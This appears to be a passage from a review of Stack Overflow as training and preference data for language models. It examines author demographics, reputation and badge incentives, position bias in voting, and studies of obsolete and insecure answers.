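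A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, so Amendola and colleagues compared quality directly. They took threads with answers from both a man and a woman and had five language models rank the answers without seeing who wrote them. One set of threads had 24,496 questions and included only answers posted by the time of the accepted one. The other had 48,268 and allowed an extra day. Each model ranked the answers three times, with the answers shown in a different order each time, and the researchers kept only threads where its first choice was consistent enough.

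The models chose the accepted answer in 48% to 68% of threads. In some of the others, the model chose a man's answer where the asker had accepted a woman's, and in some it did the reverse. The rates of these two kinds of disagreement differed by at most 1.69 percentage points for any model. Amendola and colleagues conclude that men and women give equally good answers and that gender has no substantial effect on which answer the asker accepts.

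The balance between disagreements is good evidence for the second conclusion, but it doesn't establish the first by itself. If askers and models both preferred the man's answer in 60 threads out of 100, their disagreements could still balance perfectly. But other figures in the study suggest that men's and women's answers did fairly equally well. In the smaller set, women wrote about 46% of the answers and, judging from the averages per person, about half of the accepted ones.

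The method is better at ruling out a large difference than a small one, because mistaken gender labels and unreliable judgements of quality both tend to hide real differences. Quality proved hard to judge. Ten paid raters with technical jobs assessed each of 184 questions, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their combined choice matched the accepted answer 66% of the time. The best-performing model matched the raters 76% of the time on the 104 questions where it gave a consistent answer. The models may also have been trained on Stack Overflow, so they could have learned some of its members' preferences.

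Threads with answers from both men and women are also unusual. The smaller set contains 0.58% of the questions in the 2017–2024 data, and the people answering them are far more active than most. The result therefore applies to experienced members answering popular questions and may not hold for the many people who answered once and left.

Answer length was more closely linked to acceptance than gender was. In the smaller set, the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time, compared with roughly half expected by chance, given about two answers per thread. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, and the others averaged 754. Longer answers may be more helpful, but training a model on accepted answers would still skew its data toward longer text.

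### Why some people don't answer

In *From Asking to Answering*, Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020) studied 1.19 million members who had posted at least five times. Nearly a third had only asked questions. Most members who posted one answer went on to post more, so the first answer seems to be the hardest one to post.

The researchers could estimate both gender and location for about 184,000 of these members. Among them, women's odds of ever having answered were 52% lower than those of men with similar accounts and interests. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 80% of a group of men have answered, their odds are 4 to 1. Odds 52% lower would mean that about 66% of women have answered. Women who did answer had asked about 12% more questions beforehand. The study can't show why, since people less interested in answering may differ in ways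 a profile doesn't record.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons. Ford, Smith and colleagues interviewed and surveyed users for *Paradise Unplugged* (2016). According to May and colleagues, women in that study said they didn't know about some of the site's features, found the community's size intimidating and feared they weren't qualified. Amendola and colleagues add that women reported more barriers than men and felt overwhelmed by the competition. Men can have the same worries, and people who agree to an interview may have stronger views than most, so such studies are better for identifying barriers than for measuring how many people each one keeps away.

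Written survey comments include similar complaints. Amendola and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Brooke of what users wanted to change about Stack Overflow, which found that words such as "complex" and "algorithm" were typical of men's comments, while "condescending" and "rude" were among those typical of women's. In the 2022 survey, 43% of men considered themselves part of the Stack Overflow community, compared with 33% of women and 28% of non-binary people.

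In its survey, Stack Overflow (2018) found that the shortfall was concentrated among less experienced women, who were about 15 percentage points less likely to feel part of the community. The company noted that this might be survivorship bias, since women who felt unwelcome may have left before they became experienced. Any study of current authors has the same problem, because it misses people who tried the site and gave up.

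Women may also be more willing to take part when other women are present. In the threads that Amendola and colleagues studied, women answered questions from women 19% to 32% more often than if they had ignored the asker's gender. Men showed almost no preference. Men asked about 80% of those questions, so women had relatively few chances to answer another woman.

It is hard to say how much programming answers would change if a different group of people wrote them. Bachschi and colleagues point to OpenStreetMap, a map built by volunteers, where the predominance of men has led to a shortage of information relevant to women. A question about parsing dates probably has much the same answer whoever writes it. People's backgrounds can have more effect on which problems they ask about and on the tone of their replies.

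### Countries and languages

Bachschi and colleagues also compared the countries in members' profiles with those in Stack Overflow's 2019 survey. They could work out a location for 47% of the active members. Apart from India, the leading countries had similar shares in both sources.

| Country | Profiles, 2019 | Survey, 2019 | Survey, 2022 | Survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 23.6% | 18.9% | 20.4% |
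| India | 17.8% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Germany | 4.9% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| Canada | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

India's share was much higher among people who posted than among survey respondents. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the software recognised English place names best and could miss a German who wrote "Deutschland". Indians may also have been more likely to fill in their location. But if the profiles are roughly right, the survey underestimates how much of the text comes from India. It probably also underestimates how much comes from newer programmers, since Indian respondents in 2022 had been coding for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 15.6 for Americans.

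After adjusting for other traits, Bachschi and colleagues found that active members in the "global north", roughly the richer countries, had slightly lower odds of ever answering than active members elsewhere. Getting people from poorer countries to join and post at all may therefore be harder than getting them to move from asking questions to answering them.

Language is one likely reason some people never join. Stack Overflow's main site requires English, and Bachschi and colleagues cite an analysis in which many users mentioned English as a reason they hesitated to contribute. Stack Overflow also has sites in Russian, Portuguese, Spanish and Japanese, but they describe the Russian and Portuguese ones as a fraction of the size of the main site. A small site has fewer people to answer questions, which gives programmers a reason to use the English one if they can.

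An author's country is a poor guide to the language they post in. A programmer in São Paulo who posts on the main site adds to Brazil's share of the authors but writes in English. A training set could include authors from nearly every country and still have very little programming help in most of their languages. It would also underrepresent people who can't write comfortably in English.

The survey has especially few respondents from East Asia. In 2022, Japan had only 333, fewer than Bulgaria, and China had 632, less than half as many as the Netherlands. Many programmers in these countries presumably get help elsewhere, in their own languages. The survey gives almost no information about who writes on Zhihu, and little more about who writes on Quora, where most subjects are unrelated to programming.

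Culture may also affect how people use question-and-answer sites. Bachschi and colleagues cite earlier research that links cultural attitudes to differences in use. Comparing posts from different sites can't isolate that effect. A Zhihu answer might be longer and more personal than a Stack Overflow answer because of its author's culture, or because the two sites differ in format and in the questions they accept. A fairer test would compare people from different countries who answer similar questions on the same site.

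### A small group of prolific authors

Counting authors gives everyone the same weight, but a training set contains far more text from some people than from others. In Bachschi and colleagues' data, the 1.19 million members with at least five posts wrote 84% of the 45 million posts, an average of about 32 each.

Reputation is even more concentrated. In each of the large programming subjects the researchers compared, the top tenth of members held between 77% and 89% of the reputation. C++ and Python were at the upper end, and Ajax, an older technique for updating web pages, was at the lower end. These figures show that highly voted answers come disproportionately from a small group, but they don't directly measure how much text that group wrote, since a member can earn thousands of points from one popular answer. Dataset compilers who select answers by votes, or use votes to make preference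 data, probably rely on that group even more than those who keep every answer.

This concentration can make a large dataset less varied than it looks. Suppose one expert has written 2,000 answers about Python dates and always recommends the same library. On the choice of library, those answers amount to one person's opinion. If 2,000 different people had each recommended it once, a model would see much the same advice, but the advice would be better evidence of what Python programmers prefer. The Pile's format removes usernames, so nobody with only the training text can tell the two cases apart.

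## Studies of rewards: why people answer

The experts who write much of Stack Overflow are unpaid, but they get reputation, badges, the satisfaction of having helped, and perhaps a better job. These rewards can skew the text by giving members reasons to pick some questions over others and to answer in a certain way.

### What members say

According to earlier research that Pang and colleagues summarise, people share knowledge online partly out of reciprocity, but also because they enjoy it, want a good reputation, and like feeling capable. These internal motives seem to be strongest when the community also visibly rewards contributions.

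Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, asked 70 Stack Overflow members why they took part. About 87% said they wanted to increase their own knowledge, and 69% wanted to contribute to the community. Half wanted reputation, and only 24% wanted badges.

The researchers recruited these members through an advertisement on the site and paid them $10 each, so the sample is small and self-selected. The question was also about taking part in general, so someone who only asks questions could truthfully say they came to learn. Some members may have said they wanted to help because it sounds better than wanting points, and even an honest person may not know why they log in on a particular evening. Other researchers have therefore looked at what members do when they are close to a reward, or when it stops mattering to them.

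### Badges

Stack Overflow has over 100 badges. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) studied two that reward voting: Civic Duty, for 300 votes, and Electorate, for 600 votes on questions. Using the site's records from 2008 to 2010, they aligned members' activity around the day each earned the badge, and included only people who were active for at least 60 days both before and after that day.

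Members voted substantially more before earning the badge, then almost immediately fell back to near their old rate. In the days before earning Electorate, they also voted less on answers, apparently because they had switched to voting on questions. The rates at which they asked and answered questions stayed about the same.

But part of such a rise would appear even if nobody cared about badges. Suppose a member casts 20 votes on half of all days, at random, and none on the rest, for an average of 10 a day. The vote that earns the badge has to fall on a day when they vote, so their count for that day is always 20. Hoernle and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a member's habits never change and the badge takes many votes to earn, the expected count on the day they earn it is

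mean + variance / mean

which in this example is 10 + 100/10 = 20.

Hoernle and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to 6,916 members who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019, allowing its effect to vary from person to person. About 21% voted much more as they got closer to the badge and then almost stopped. Another 42% showed no change, and the other 37% fitted neither pattern well. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also found that the response depends on the type of user.

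Because the Electorate and Civic Duty badges both reward voting, these studies can't show whether badges change what people write. They are more useful as evidence about who votes. Members with the Electorate badge were only 0.18% of the people who had ever voted on Stack Overflow, but they had cast 38.4% of the votes. Another 0.64% had Civic Duty but not Electorate, and they had cast 32.8%. Preference data made from votes therefore mostly reflects the taste of fewer than 1% of voters, who had cast about 71% of all votes.

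Members seeking the Electorate badge may also have cast some votes more to earn it than to judge the post. Anderson and colleagues found that members' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the badge than afterwards. They don't report whether votes on answers changed similarly.

### New jobs

May and colleagues note that recruiters often look at Stack Overflow profiles. For some years the site also ran a service, Stack Overflow Careers, that let members show their reputation on a CV. If people answer partly to impress employers, they should answer less once they have a new job.

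*What Makes Geeks Tick?* (Xu, Nian and Cabral, 2020) found that people contribute partly to impress potential employers. People who find a new job have less reason to do this, but they also have less free time, so the study compared activity that earns reputation with activity that doesn't. After people found a new job, activity that earns reputation fell by 23.7% and other activity fell by 7.4%. If being busy reduces both equally, the remaining 16.3 percentage points of the larger drop come from having less reason to impress employers.

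An early draft, Xu, Nian and Cabral (2014), used a sample of 780 people in the United States who had a CV on Stack Overflow Careers and had moved from one job to another within about a month. The researchers compared these people's answers with their edits to other people's posts, over several months before and after the move. People might also have less to contribute if their new job involved an unfamiliar programming language, so the researchers compared members whose old and new jobs needed similar skills with members whose jobs differed. The published paper reports evidence against that explanation.

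The estimate still depends on editing being a fair comparison. Fixing a typo takes a minute, but writing an answer may not fit into a busy week, so a lack of time could reduce answering more than editing. People who post a CV on a careers site also presumably care more about their careers than the average member, so 16 points is a poor guide to everyone else.

Career motives could also affect which subjects get answers. *When to Signal?* (Lee, Park and Zaggl, 2021) combined the activity of 72,444 Stack Overflow members up to June 2013 with British job advertisements for 113 programming languages. It used the length of a member's CV as a rough measure of interest in a career. Members with longer CVs contributed more, and the link was stronger in languages with more vacancies and higher pay, and particularly strong for posts that could earn more reputation.

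A dataset might therefore have extra text about the languages employers wanted at the time. But these are correlations, and an energetic person may write both a long CV and a lot of answers. Languages with many jobs also tend to have many questions, which gives such a person more to answer.

### Which answers pay

The points system suggests more specific skews. In 2018, besides the 10 points for each upvote, answerers earned 15 if the asker accepted their answer and lost 2 for each downvote, according to May and colleagues. An approved edit to someone else's post earned 2 points, up to a lifetime limit of 1,000. Their list of rewards didn't include comments.

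Suppose an answer about Python dates takes five minutes to write, 10,000 people read it and one in 500 upvotes it. The author gets 20 upvotes, or 200 points. An answer about the faulty barcode scanner takes an evening of testing. One in 100 readers upvotes it, but only 200 people read it, so the author gets 20 points. People who answer for points therefore have reason to choose quick answers to common questions over slow answers to rare ones.

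The penalty for mistakes is small under this system. An answer with one upvote and four downvotes has a score of −3, but its author still gains 2 points. A reader who downvotes a wrong answer loses a point. These rules should encourage people to post guesses and discourage others from downvoting them.

The rewards for correcting answers are small too. Someone who notices a mistake in an accepted answer gets nothing for a comment and at most 2 points for an edit. They could write a better answer, but the asker has already awarded the 15 points for acceptance. Mistakes in accepted answers therefore probably stay uncorrected for longer than they should. If members also write with recruiters in mind, they have a reason to sound sure of themselves and leave out their doubts.

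Researchers have checked only some of these predictions. Lee and colleagues' finding about posts that can earn more reputation fits the first one. So do the complaints Bachschi and colleagues report from newcomers, who say that the easy questions are gone and that fast answerers take many of the new ones. However, few people own the barcode scanner, so questions about it would get few answers even on a site without points. To show that points cause the neglect, a researcher would need to see what happens when the points change.

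Negative feedback also seems to matter. Bachschi and colleagues found that in parts of Stack Overflow where downvotes made up a higher share of votes, members who had been asking questions were less likely to start answering, and those who did took longer to start. Harsh voting may drive people away, or some subjects may attract both weak posts and hesitant members.

### Being first

Answering quickly has advantages beyond points. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research on Stack Overflow which found that askers tended to prefer the first answer. The same research found that early answerers had higher reputations than later ones, so skill could explain part of the advantage.

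The first answer is also often the only one. In the 250 Stack Exchange communities that Burghardt and colleagues studied, about 10% of questions had no answer and 42% had exactly one, so about 47% of answered questions (42/90) had a single answer. When there are other answers, the first has had longer to collect votes.

The order in which people posted answers made little difference once the researchers controlled for an answer's place on the page, its length and several other features. The median time was 2.77 hours to the first answer and 4.47 hours to the accepted answer, which suggests that many askers accept a later one.

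Some of the advantage of answering early on Stack Overflow used to come from the layout. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and then it switched to random order. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it. They used only votes cast for one of two tied answers before the asker had accepted any answer.

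The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first. On pages with 15 answers, it got about 45% of the votes under the old rule and 35% under the random one. Random order puts it first half the time, so its share when listed second must have been about 25%:

(45% + 25%) / 2 = 35%

Moving the same answer above its rival therefore nearly doubled its chances. The voters may have changed as the site grew, but the researchers got similar results using only the six months on either side of the change.

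Random order removed this advantage only for tied answers. An early answer can still get a vote or two before others are posted, which puts it at the top, where more people see it.

### Position, length and acceptance

Burghardt and colleagues (2016) used 23 million votes cast up to September 2014 for their main analysis. They reconstructed what each page looked like just before someone voted or accepted an answer, and estimated how well a dozen features of an answer predicted whether people would choose it.

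The two best predictors of an answer's success were its position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers. Both mattered more as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20, and more to askers than to voters. The author's reputation had little effect, so at least in these data, fame alone did not bring many votes. Readability and the number of links also had little effect, which is some evidence against the idea that voters reward polish. Neither measure captures how confident an answer sounds, so the prediction about confidence remains untested.

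An answer benefits from being longer than the other answers. A 300-word answer contains three-quarters of the total words when the only other answer has 100, but just a quarter when the other has 900. After allowing for this share, the researchers found that a higher word count was, if anything, a slight disadvantage. They suspect that a relatively long answer attracts attention. It may also be more complete, and data from the site can't separate the two explanations. Similarly, an answer may be at the top because it is the best one.

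To get around this problem, Burghardt and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Each worker chose the best answer to ten questions from Stack Exchange's site for English learners, with two or eight answers per question. For 270 workers, the answers appeared in random order without scores. Another 228 saw a score beside each answer, highest first, and believed it counted earlier workers' choices. The scores were actually random, so the top answer was no better than the others on average.

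With these false scores, workers chose the top answer 58% of the time when there were two answers, and one of the top four 68% of the time when there were eight. Without scores, they still favoured the top of a list of eight but slightly preferred the second of two, which the researchers couldn't explain.

The scores affected workers' choices mainly by changing the order of the answers. Among answers in the same position, a higher score made no measurable difference to how often workers chose them. This is evidence against simple herding, in which people vote for whatever already has the most votes. It isn't conclusive, because the page always sorted answers by score, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of score from the effect of position.

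The asker's choice has a clearer influence. In the 2016 study, people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, especially when there were many answers. Later voters may be a different group who rely more on such cues. But if acceptance itself attracts votes, one person's early decision can affect an answer's score for years. In the date thread, the hand-written code may have received some of its 11 votes only because the asker accepted it.

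The researchers also compared the experiment with 790,000 real votes on two-answer pages from Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. The top answer's share of votes was almost the same as in the experiment, where the order was meaningless. They concluded that position probably matters more than quality on most pages. That may go too far, because real voters could produce the same percentage by choosing the top answer for its quality. On pages with eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more than the paid workers did, as one would expect if it really was better.

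### What a vote measures

An answer's number of upvotes is roughly the number of people who read it multiplied by the share of them who upvote it. In the invented example above, one reader in 100 upvoted the scanner answer and one in 500 upvoted the date answer. Readers were therefore five times as likely to upvote the scanner answer, but it got a tenth as many upvotes because far fewer people read it.

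Comparing answers within a thread, as the makers of preference data do, removes the effect of the question's popularity but not the effects of timing and position. Suppose two equally good answers get 100 upvotes between them, and the one on top gets 58, as in the experiment. If neither answer is accepted, the logarithmic rule from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* gives the top answer a score of 6 (log₂(59), rounded) and the other a score of 5 (log₂(43), rounded). The dataset then labels the top answer as better, and a reward model trained on the pair learns from a difference caused entirely by the layout.

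A simple vote count can also hide a real difference between answers. In the date thread, the library function leads by only two votes, but it was posted two years after the other answer and the asker didn't accept it. Its lead would probably be larger if both answers had been posted at the same time.

The votes also don't show what the voters checked. One person may upvote an answer after running the code and another because it looks right, but both votes count the same. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, especially where mistakes are hard to spot.

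Votes still carry information about quality. In the experiment, Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions where it appeared. Answers that did well without scores also tended to do well with false scores, with a correlation of 0.67 on pages with two answers and 0.80 on pages with eight. Since the order was random in both cases, the workers must have been responding to something in the answers themselves. The researchers suggest that sites could measure this more directly by shuffling new answers and hiding their scores at first.

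Votes may also be a better guide to an answer's quality than acceptance by the asker. Burghardt and colleagues (2016) took this view because voters relied less than askers on an answer's position and length. The correlation between an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it is only 0.1 to 0.2. Reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes also score high on RewardBench, which would be unlikely if votes were mostly noise.

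However, the paid workers were judging questions about everyday English, and readers can agree on a wrong answer. A programming answer, for example, could have a security hole and still please nearly everyone who reads it.

The size of the lead helps show how far to trust a vote count. On a page with two answers, the position effect from the experiment would produce a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 (58 to 42). If both answers have been up for years and one has ten times as many votes, position alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Someone making preference data could use only pairs with a wide margin, but they would lose many threads on rare subjects, where no answer gets enough votes to lead by that much.

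## Content checks: what posts cover and get wrong

Readers can agree on a wrong answer, so researchers also compare posts with sources outside the site. To check correctness, they have used current documentation, the latest version of a software project and lists of insecure coding practices. Published error rates for Stack Overflow depend heavily on the standard used and range from well under 1% to 100%. Measuring coverage also requires an outside standard, such as a count of the languages programmers use.

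### Which subjects have threads

Members use Stack Overflow's tags unevenly. Amendola and colleagues counted tags on 4.3 million questions from 2017 to 2024. Of roughly 53,000 tags, half appeared about nine times or fewer, while each of the top 528 appeared at least 2,697 times. Some rare tags belong to products that hardly anyone uses, so a rare tag isn't always a serious gap. But a model trained on these threads would get thousands of examples for a popular library and a handful for most others.

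A smaller sample makes this worse because rare subjects disappear first. The study has two sets of threads with answers from both men and women. The smaller set included nearly all of the top 528 tags but only 23% of the tags used at least nine times.

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (Ghimire and Gupta, 2026) counted people instead of questions, so that a prolific member couldn't inflate a language's share. It covered 435,803 members who had posted at least twice in each of two or more languages. This filter removed 82% of the members who had posted about any language, including everyone who had posted about only one. JavaScript appeared in 29% of the remaining members' histories, Python in 24% and Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, in 5.5%.

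These shares don't measure how much people use each language. A survey usually asks what people have worked with, so someone who writes Bash every week without trouble counts as a user. On Stack Overflow, that person shows up only if they ask or answer a question about it.

A tool with many questions may therefore be confusing rather than popular. Suppose one tool has 200,000 users, and one in 20 of them posts a question each year. Its rival has 20,000 users, who each post one question a year. The rival gets 20,000 questions to the first tool's 10,000, although it has a tenth of the users. The rival may have obscure error messages or a poor manual, or it may change every few months. The threads are a badly skewed sample of the tools people use but a much better sample of the problems they have, because the rival's users do have more problems.

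Posts can also be compared with public code, though companies keep much of their code private. Ghimire and Gupta describe an earlier study by Cherny-Shahar and Feitelson that covered 414,486 GitHub projects and 22 million Stack Overflow questions. It focused on how programmers combine languages, not on whether each language's share of questions is proportionate to its use.

The mix also depends on when people posted. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) counted new code snippets each month and found that Java and JavaScript peaked between 2013 and 2018 and then declined, while C and C++ stayed fairly steady at a lower level. A dataset covering every year gives a lot of weight to what programmers were doing when the site was busiest.

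The most useful way to judge posts as training data for a language model is to compare them with what people ask AI assistants. A researcher could sample those requests, look for the closest thread to each, and count how many have no good match. Some of the gaps would probably come from the site's limits on duplicates and opinion questions. Assistant users can ask the same beginner's question as everyone else, paste in an employer's private code, or request a complete program. Threads would probably match requests to explain an error message better than requests to build something.

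Even a question that is a good match may have no answer. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, collected 674,425 questions from July to November 2022 and found that 249,617, or 37%, had no answer by the end of that period. Some were only days old, so the share that stayed unanswered was probably lower. Unanswered questions are good evidence of what people need help with, but datasets that require a well-rated answer leave them out.

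### Answers that go out of date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for outdated answers by searching the comments in an August 2017 data dump for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded threads where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since the whole discussion might be about old software. This left 52,177 answers, and a hand check of 669 suggested that 75% were obsolete.

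That is about 0.2% of the site's 23 million answers at the time, even counting the false alarms. The figure is a minimum, because a reader has to notice the problem, comment on it and use one of those words.

The same researchers also ran a check that didn't depend on readers. Internet protocols are defined in numbered documents called RFCs, and new RFCs regularly replace old ones. Half of the 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs (10,793) cited one that had since been replaced, and members had updated only 611 of these answers. But a new RFC may repeat most of the old one, so an outdated citation doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong. Neither 0.2% nor 50% is a good estimate for the whole site.

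Many flagged answers were probably out of date when posted, since 58.4% received the complaint within 24 hours. But this method catches early mistakes better than late ones, because the asker and rival answerers are reading the thread on the first day and perhaps nobody is reading it five years later.

Complaints about obsolete answers often led to no change. In the hand-checked sample, members updated 20.5% of the obsolete answers and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases, taking 118 days on average. Of all the flagged answers, 44.1% were accepted answers, and the researchers found no case where the asker later accepted a different one. About 64% of the obsolete answers still worked for people with older software, so deleting them all would have removed some useful answers.

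In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues searched for matches between 72,365 Java snippets in accepted answers and 111 open-source projects. They found evidence that members had copied 153 snippets from the projects. Of these, 100 (65%) were outdated because the project's developers had since changed or removed the code. Most of the changes were improvements, and only 10 of the 153 snippets (under 7%) contained a bug that the developers had since fixed. These percentages describe code copied from large projects, which is a tiny part of the site.

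When the researchers rechecked the 100 outdated answers in May 2018, 99 were still accepted. Five threads had another answer with more votes, and six of the outdated answers had a comment warning of a problem.

### What a model loses without dates and comments

One of those six answers concerns Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data across many computers. In March 2014, a member explained how Hadoop compares two records and copied the relevant code from Hadoop. The code loads each record into a buffer, a temporary store, and then compares the two. The answer matched the official code, and the asker accepted it.

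That November, Hadoop's developers added a line that clears the buffer afterwards, because the old version could tie up memory unnecessarily. A comment below the answer gave the missing line and the bug report number, but nobody changed the answer itself.

Someone who visits the page can see that the answer dates from 2014 and read the correction in a comment. A model trained on text in the Pile's format would get only the Hadoop question and the old code, because the Pile's compilers removed dates and comments. If the corpus also included Hadoop's current code from GitHub, the model would get both versions, but nothing in the thread would show which was newer. Keeping the comment and the date would give the model the correction and help it tell old advice from new.

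The old Hadoop code still runs, but other changes stop code from working. Zhang and colleagues cite a comment warning that version 4.2 of AutoMapper, a library for copying data between objects, had made one of its main functions obsolete. An answer that used the function could have been good advice for version 4.1. Such changes are common. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) documents 830 outdated functions and other features, with their replacements, in 33 widely used Python libraries.

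The fix for a flawed answer is often only in the comments. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, comments gave an updated solution for 44.8% of the obsolete answers, more than twice the share that members updated. Jallow and Bugiel found a similar pattern for security. Their software identified security-related comments on 3.1 million posts, but only about 98,000 of those posts (3%) also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share is probably higher, since most edits had no description and the software mistook some ordinary comments for security warnings. Even so, a dataset without comments probably loses many warnings.

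### Insecure code

Votes and acceptance can miss security flaws because insecure code often appears to work. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched threads about Android and collected 3,834 different snippets that used security functions. Reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets from answers by hand, using a list of insecure practices such as weak encryption and passwords written into the code. The researchers then trained a classifier to label the rest. About 31% of the snippets from answers were insecure, as were 30% of those from questions.

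The researchers also searched 1.3 million free Android apps for matching code. They found it in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those had at least one insecure snippet. Most had the same one, which appeared in 180,388 apps. It switches off the check that an app is talking to the right server, which lets an attacker intercept the connection. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those searched. Some developers may have copied the code from a tutorial that Stack Overflow's members had also copied, rather than from Stack Overflow.

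Most of the matches were with code from questions, which appeared in about 198,000 apps, compared with 41,000 for code from answers. People often post code in a question because something is wrong with it. A training set that keeps only the best answers usually still includes the questions, along with any faulty code in them.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied Java code that appeared in similar form in more than one place on the site. They labelled it by hand and found that 644 of 1,429 answers (45%) were insecure. For answers about encrypted connections, the figure was 70%. Some of the code used methods that were normal when it was posted, so the label partly reflects the code's age. But at least 41% of the answers from each year between 2008 and 2017 were insecure, so age can't be the whole explanation.

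Acceptance did not distinguish secure answers from insecure ones. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as for answers overall. Members with at least 20,000 reputation points did a little better, with 26 insecure answers out of 72 (36%), although that sample is small.

Votes pointed the wrong way. Insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for secure ones. Their threads also had more views, 36,508 on average compared with 18,713. Dividing the average score by the average number of views gives:

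14 / 36,508 ≈ 3.8 points per 10,000 views for insecure answers

5 / 18,713 ≈ 2.7 points per 10,000 views for secure answers

Popularity therefore explains much of the gap, but apparently not all. One plausible reason for the rest is that switching off a security check makes an error message disappear at once, and voters notice that more easily than the danger.

Fischer and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with insecure answers averaging 4.4 points and secure ones 4.8. Insecure answers with a warning in the comments also scored higher (15.5) than those without one (6.2). Popular answers have more readers who can write warnings, but the warnings evidently didn't keep the scores low.

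These averages compare answers across threads, so they don't directly show how often preference data, which compares answers within a thread, would favour an insecure answer. But they suggest that filtering by votes is a poor way to remove insecure code.

### Misused functions and missing licences

Code can also be unreliable because it leaves something out. *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) presents ExampleCheck, a tool that analyzes over 380,000 Java projects on GitHub to identify how programmers normally use a function. One such pattern might be closing a file after reading it. *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined* reports that the team inspected 245 of these patterns, covering 100 popular Java functions, and kept the 180 that proved valid.

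ExampleCheck found possible misuse in 31% of 217,818 posts. A hand check of 400 posts confirmed about three-quarters of the warnings, according to Chuniversiteit's *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?*, a blogger's summary of the study. That would bring the figure down to about 23%. Accepted and upvoted posts weren't necessarily more reliable than others.

The blog suggests that readers reward short, clear examples. An answer about reading a file is easier to follow without five extra lines to handle missing files and failed connections, and an experienced programmer knows to add them. Leaving them out makes sense in a lesson but can crash a finished program. A dataset of such answers is therefore skewed towards code that demonstrates an idea, even if every answer helps the person who asked.

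Copied code can also lose its licence, the terms on which other people may use it. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues found 214 snippets that closely matched code published elsewhere but lacked the original licence or had a different one. A reader could wrongly assume that Stack Overflow's own licence covered them. For 50 of them, the researchers couldn't establish who had copied from whom. A missing licence isn't always a violation, since people can republish their own code on new terms, as one developer of JFreeChart, a charting library, appears to have done.

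These snippets are only 0.3% of the 72,365 that the researchers searched, but they could find only code that matched one of 111 projects. In a survey of 201 members with high reputation, 69% said they never checked whether the licence of the code they copied conflicted with the site's. Labelling a whole data dump with Stack Overflow's licence will therefore mislabel some of the code in it.

### Do the error rates last?

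Members keep adding and editing posts, so an audit describes the site only as it was on one date. Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 studies of the security and reliability of Stack Overflow code and repeated six of them with data from 2022 or 2023. Results were stable for two of the six, both on Java encryption code, including the study by Fischer and colleagues. Results for the other four changed enough that the original conclusions no longer held.

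The share of Python questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% in the original 2018 data to 4.9% in the newer data, and the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. Some of this improvement may come from a change in the sample, because the newer one had more answers but fewer than half as many snippets. Both samples included only questions cited in a Python project on GitHub. But the number of snippets open to code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run their own commands, rose from 2,319 to 5,734.

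The number of C and C++ snippets with security weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number of snippets long enough to check grew by only 30%. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the checking software, which may explain part of the rise.

Software that works on one data dump can also fail on a later one. Another of the repeated studies used a tool that looks for insecure code by examining how members have edited a post. In the original hand check, 91% of the posts it flagged were insecure, compared with only 11% in the newer data. Using the tool to clean a training set built from the newer data would therefore mostly remove posts that weren't insecure.

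The 100% error rate comes from a JavaScript study that counted violations of coding rules. It found at least one in every snippet, but 83% of the violations were stylistic, such as missing semicolons. Hardly any code on the site would meet that standard, though most of it would still run.

| Audit | What the researchers checked | Standard | Share that failed | Did votes or acceptance help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
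| Zhang and colleagues | 23 million answers | A comment calling the answer outdated | About 0.2% | 44% of flagged answers were accepted |
| Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues | 153 copied Java snippets | The project's latest code | 65% | All were in accepted answers |
| Fischer and colleagues | 1,360 Android snippets from answers | List of insecure practices | 31% | Insecure answers scored slightly lower |
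| Chen and colleagues | 1,429 answers with repeated Java code | List of insecure practices | 45% | No, insecure answers scored higher |
| Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues | 217,818 posts with Java code | Normal use in GitHub projects | 31%, or about 23% after the hand check | No |
| Jallow and Bugiel, Python | 12,095 questions cited on GitHub | Known insecure functions | 4.9% had an insecure answer | Not compared directly |

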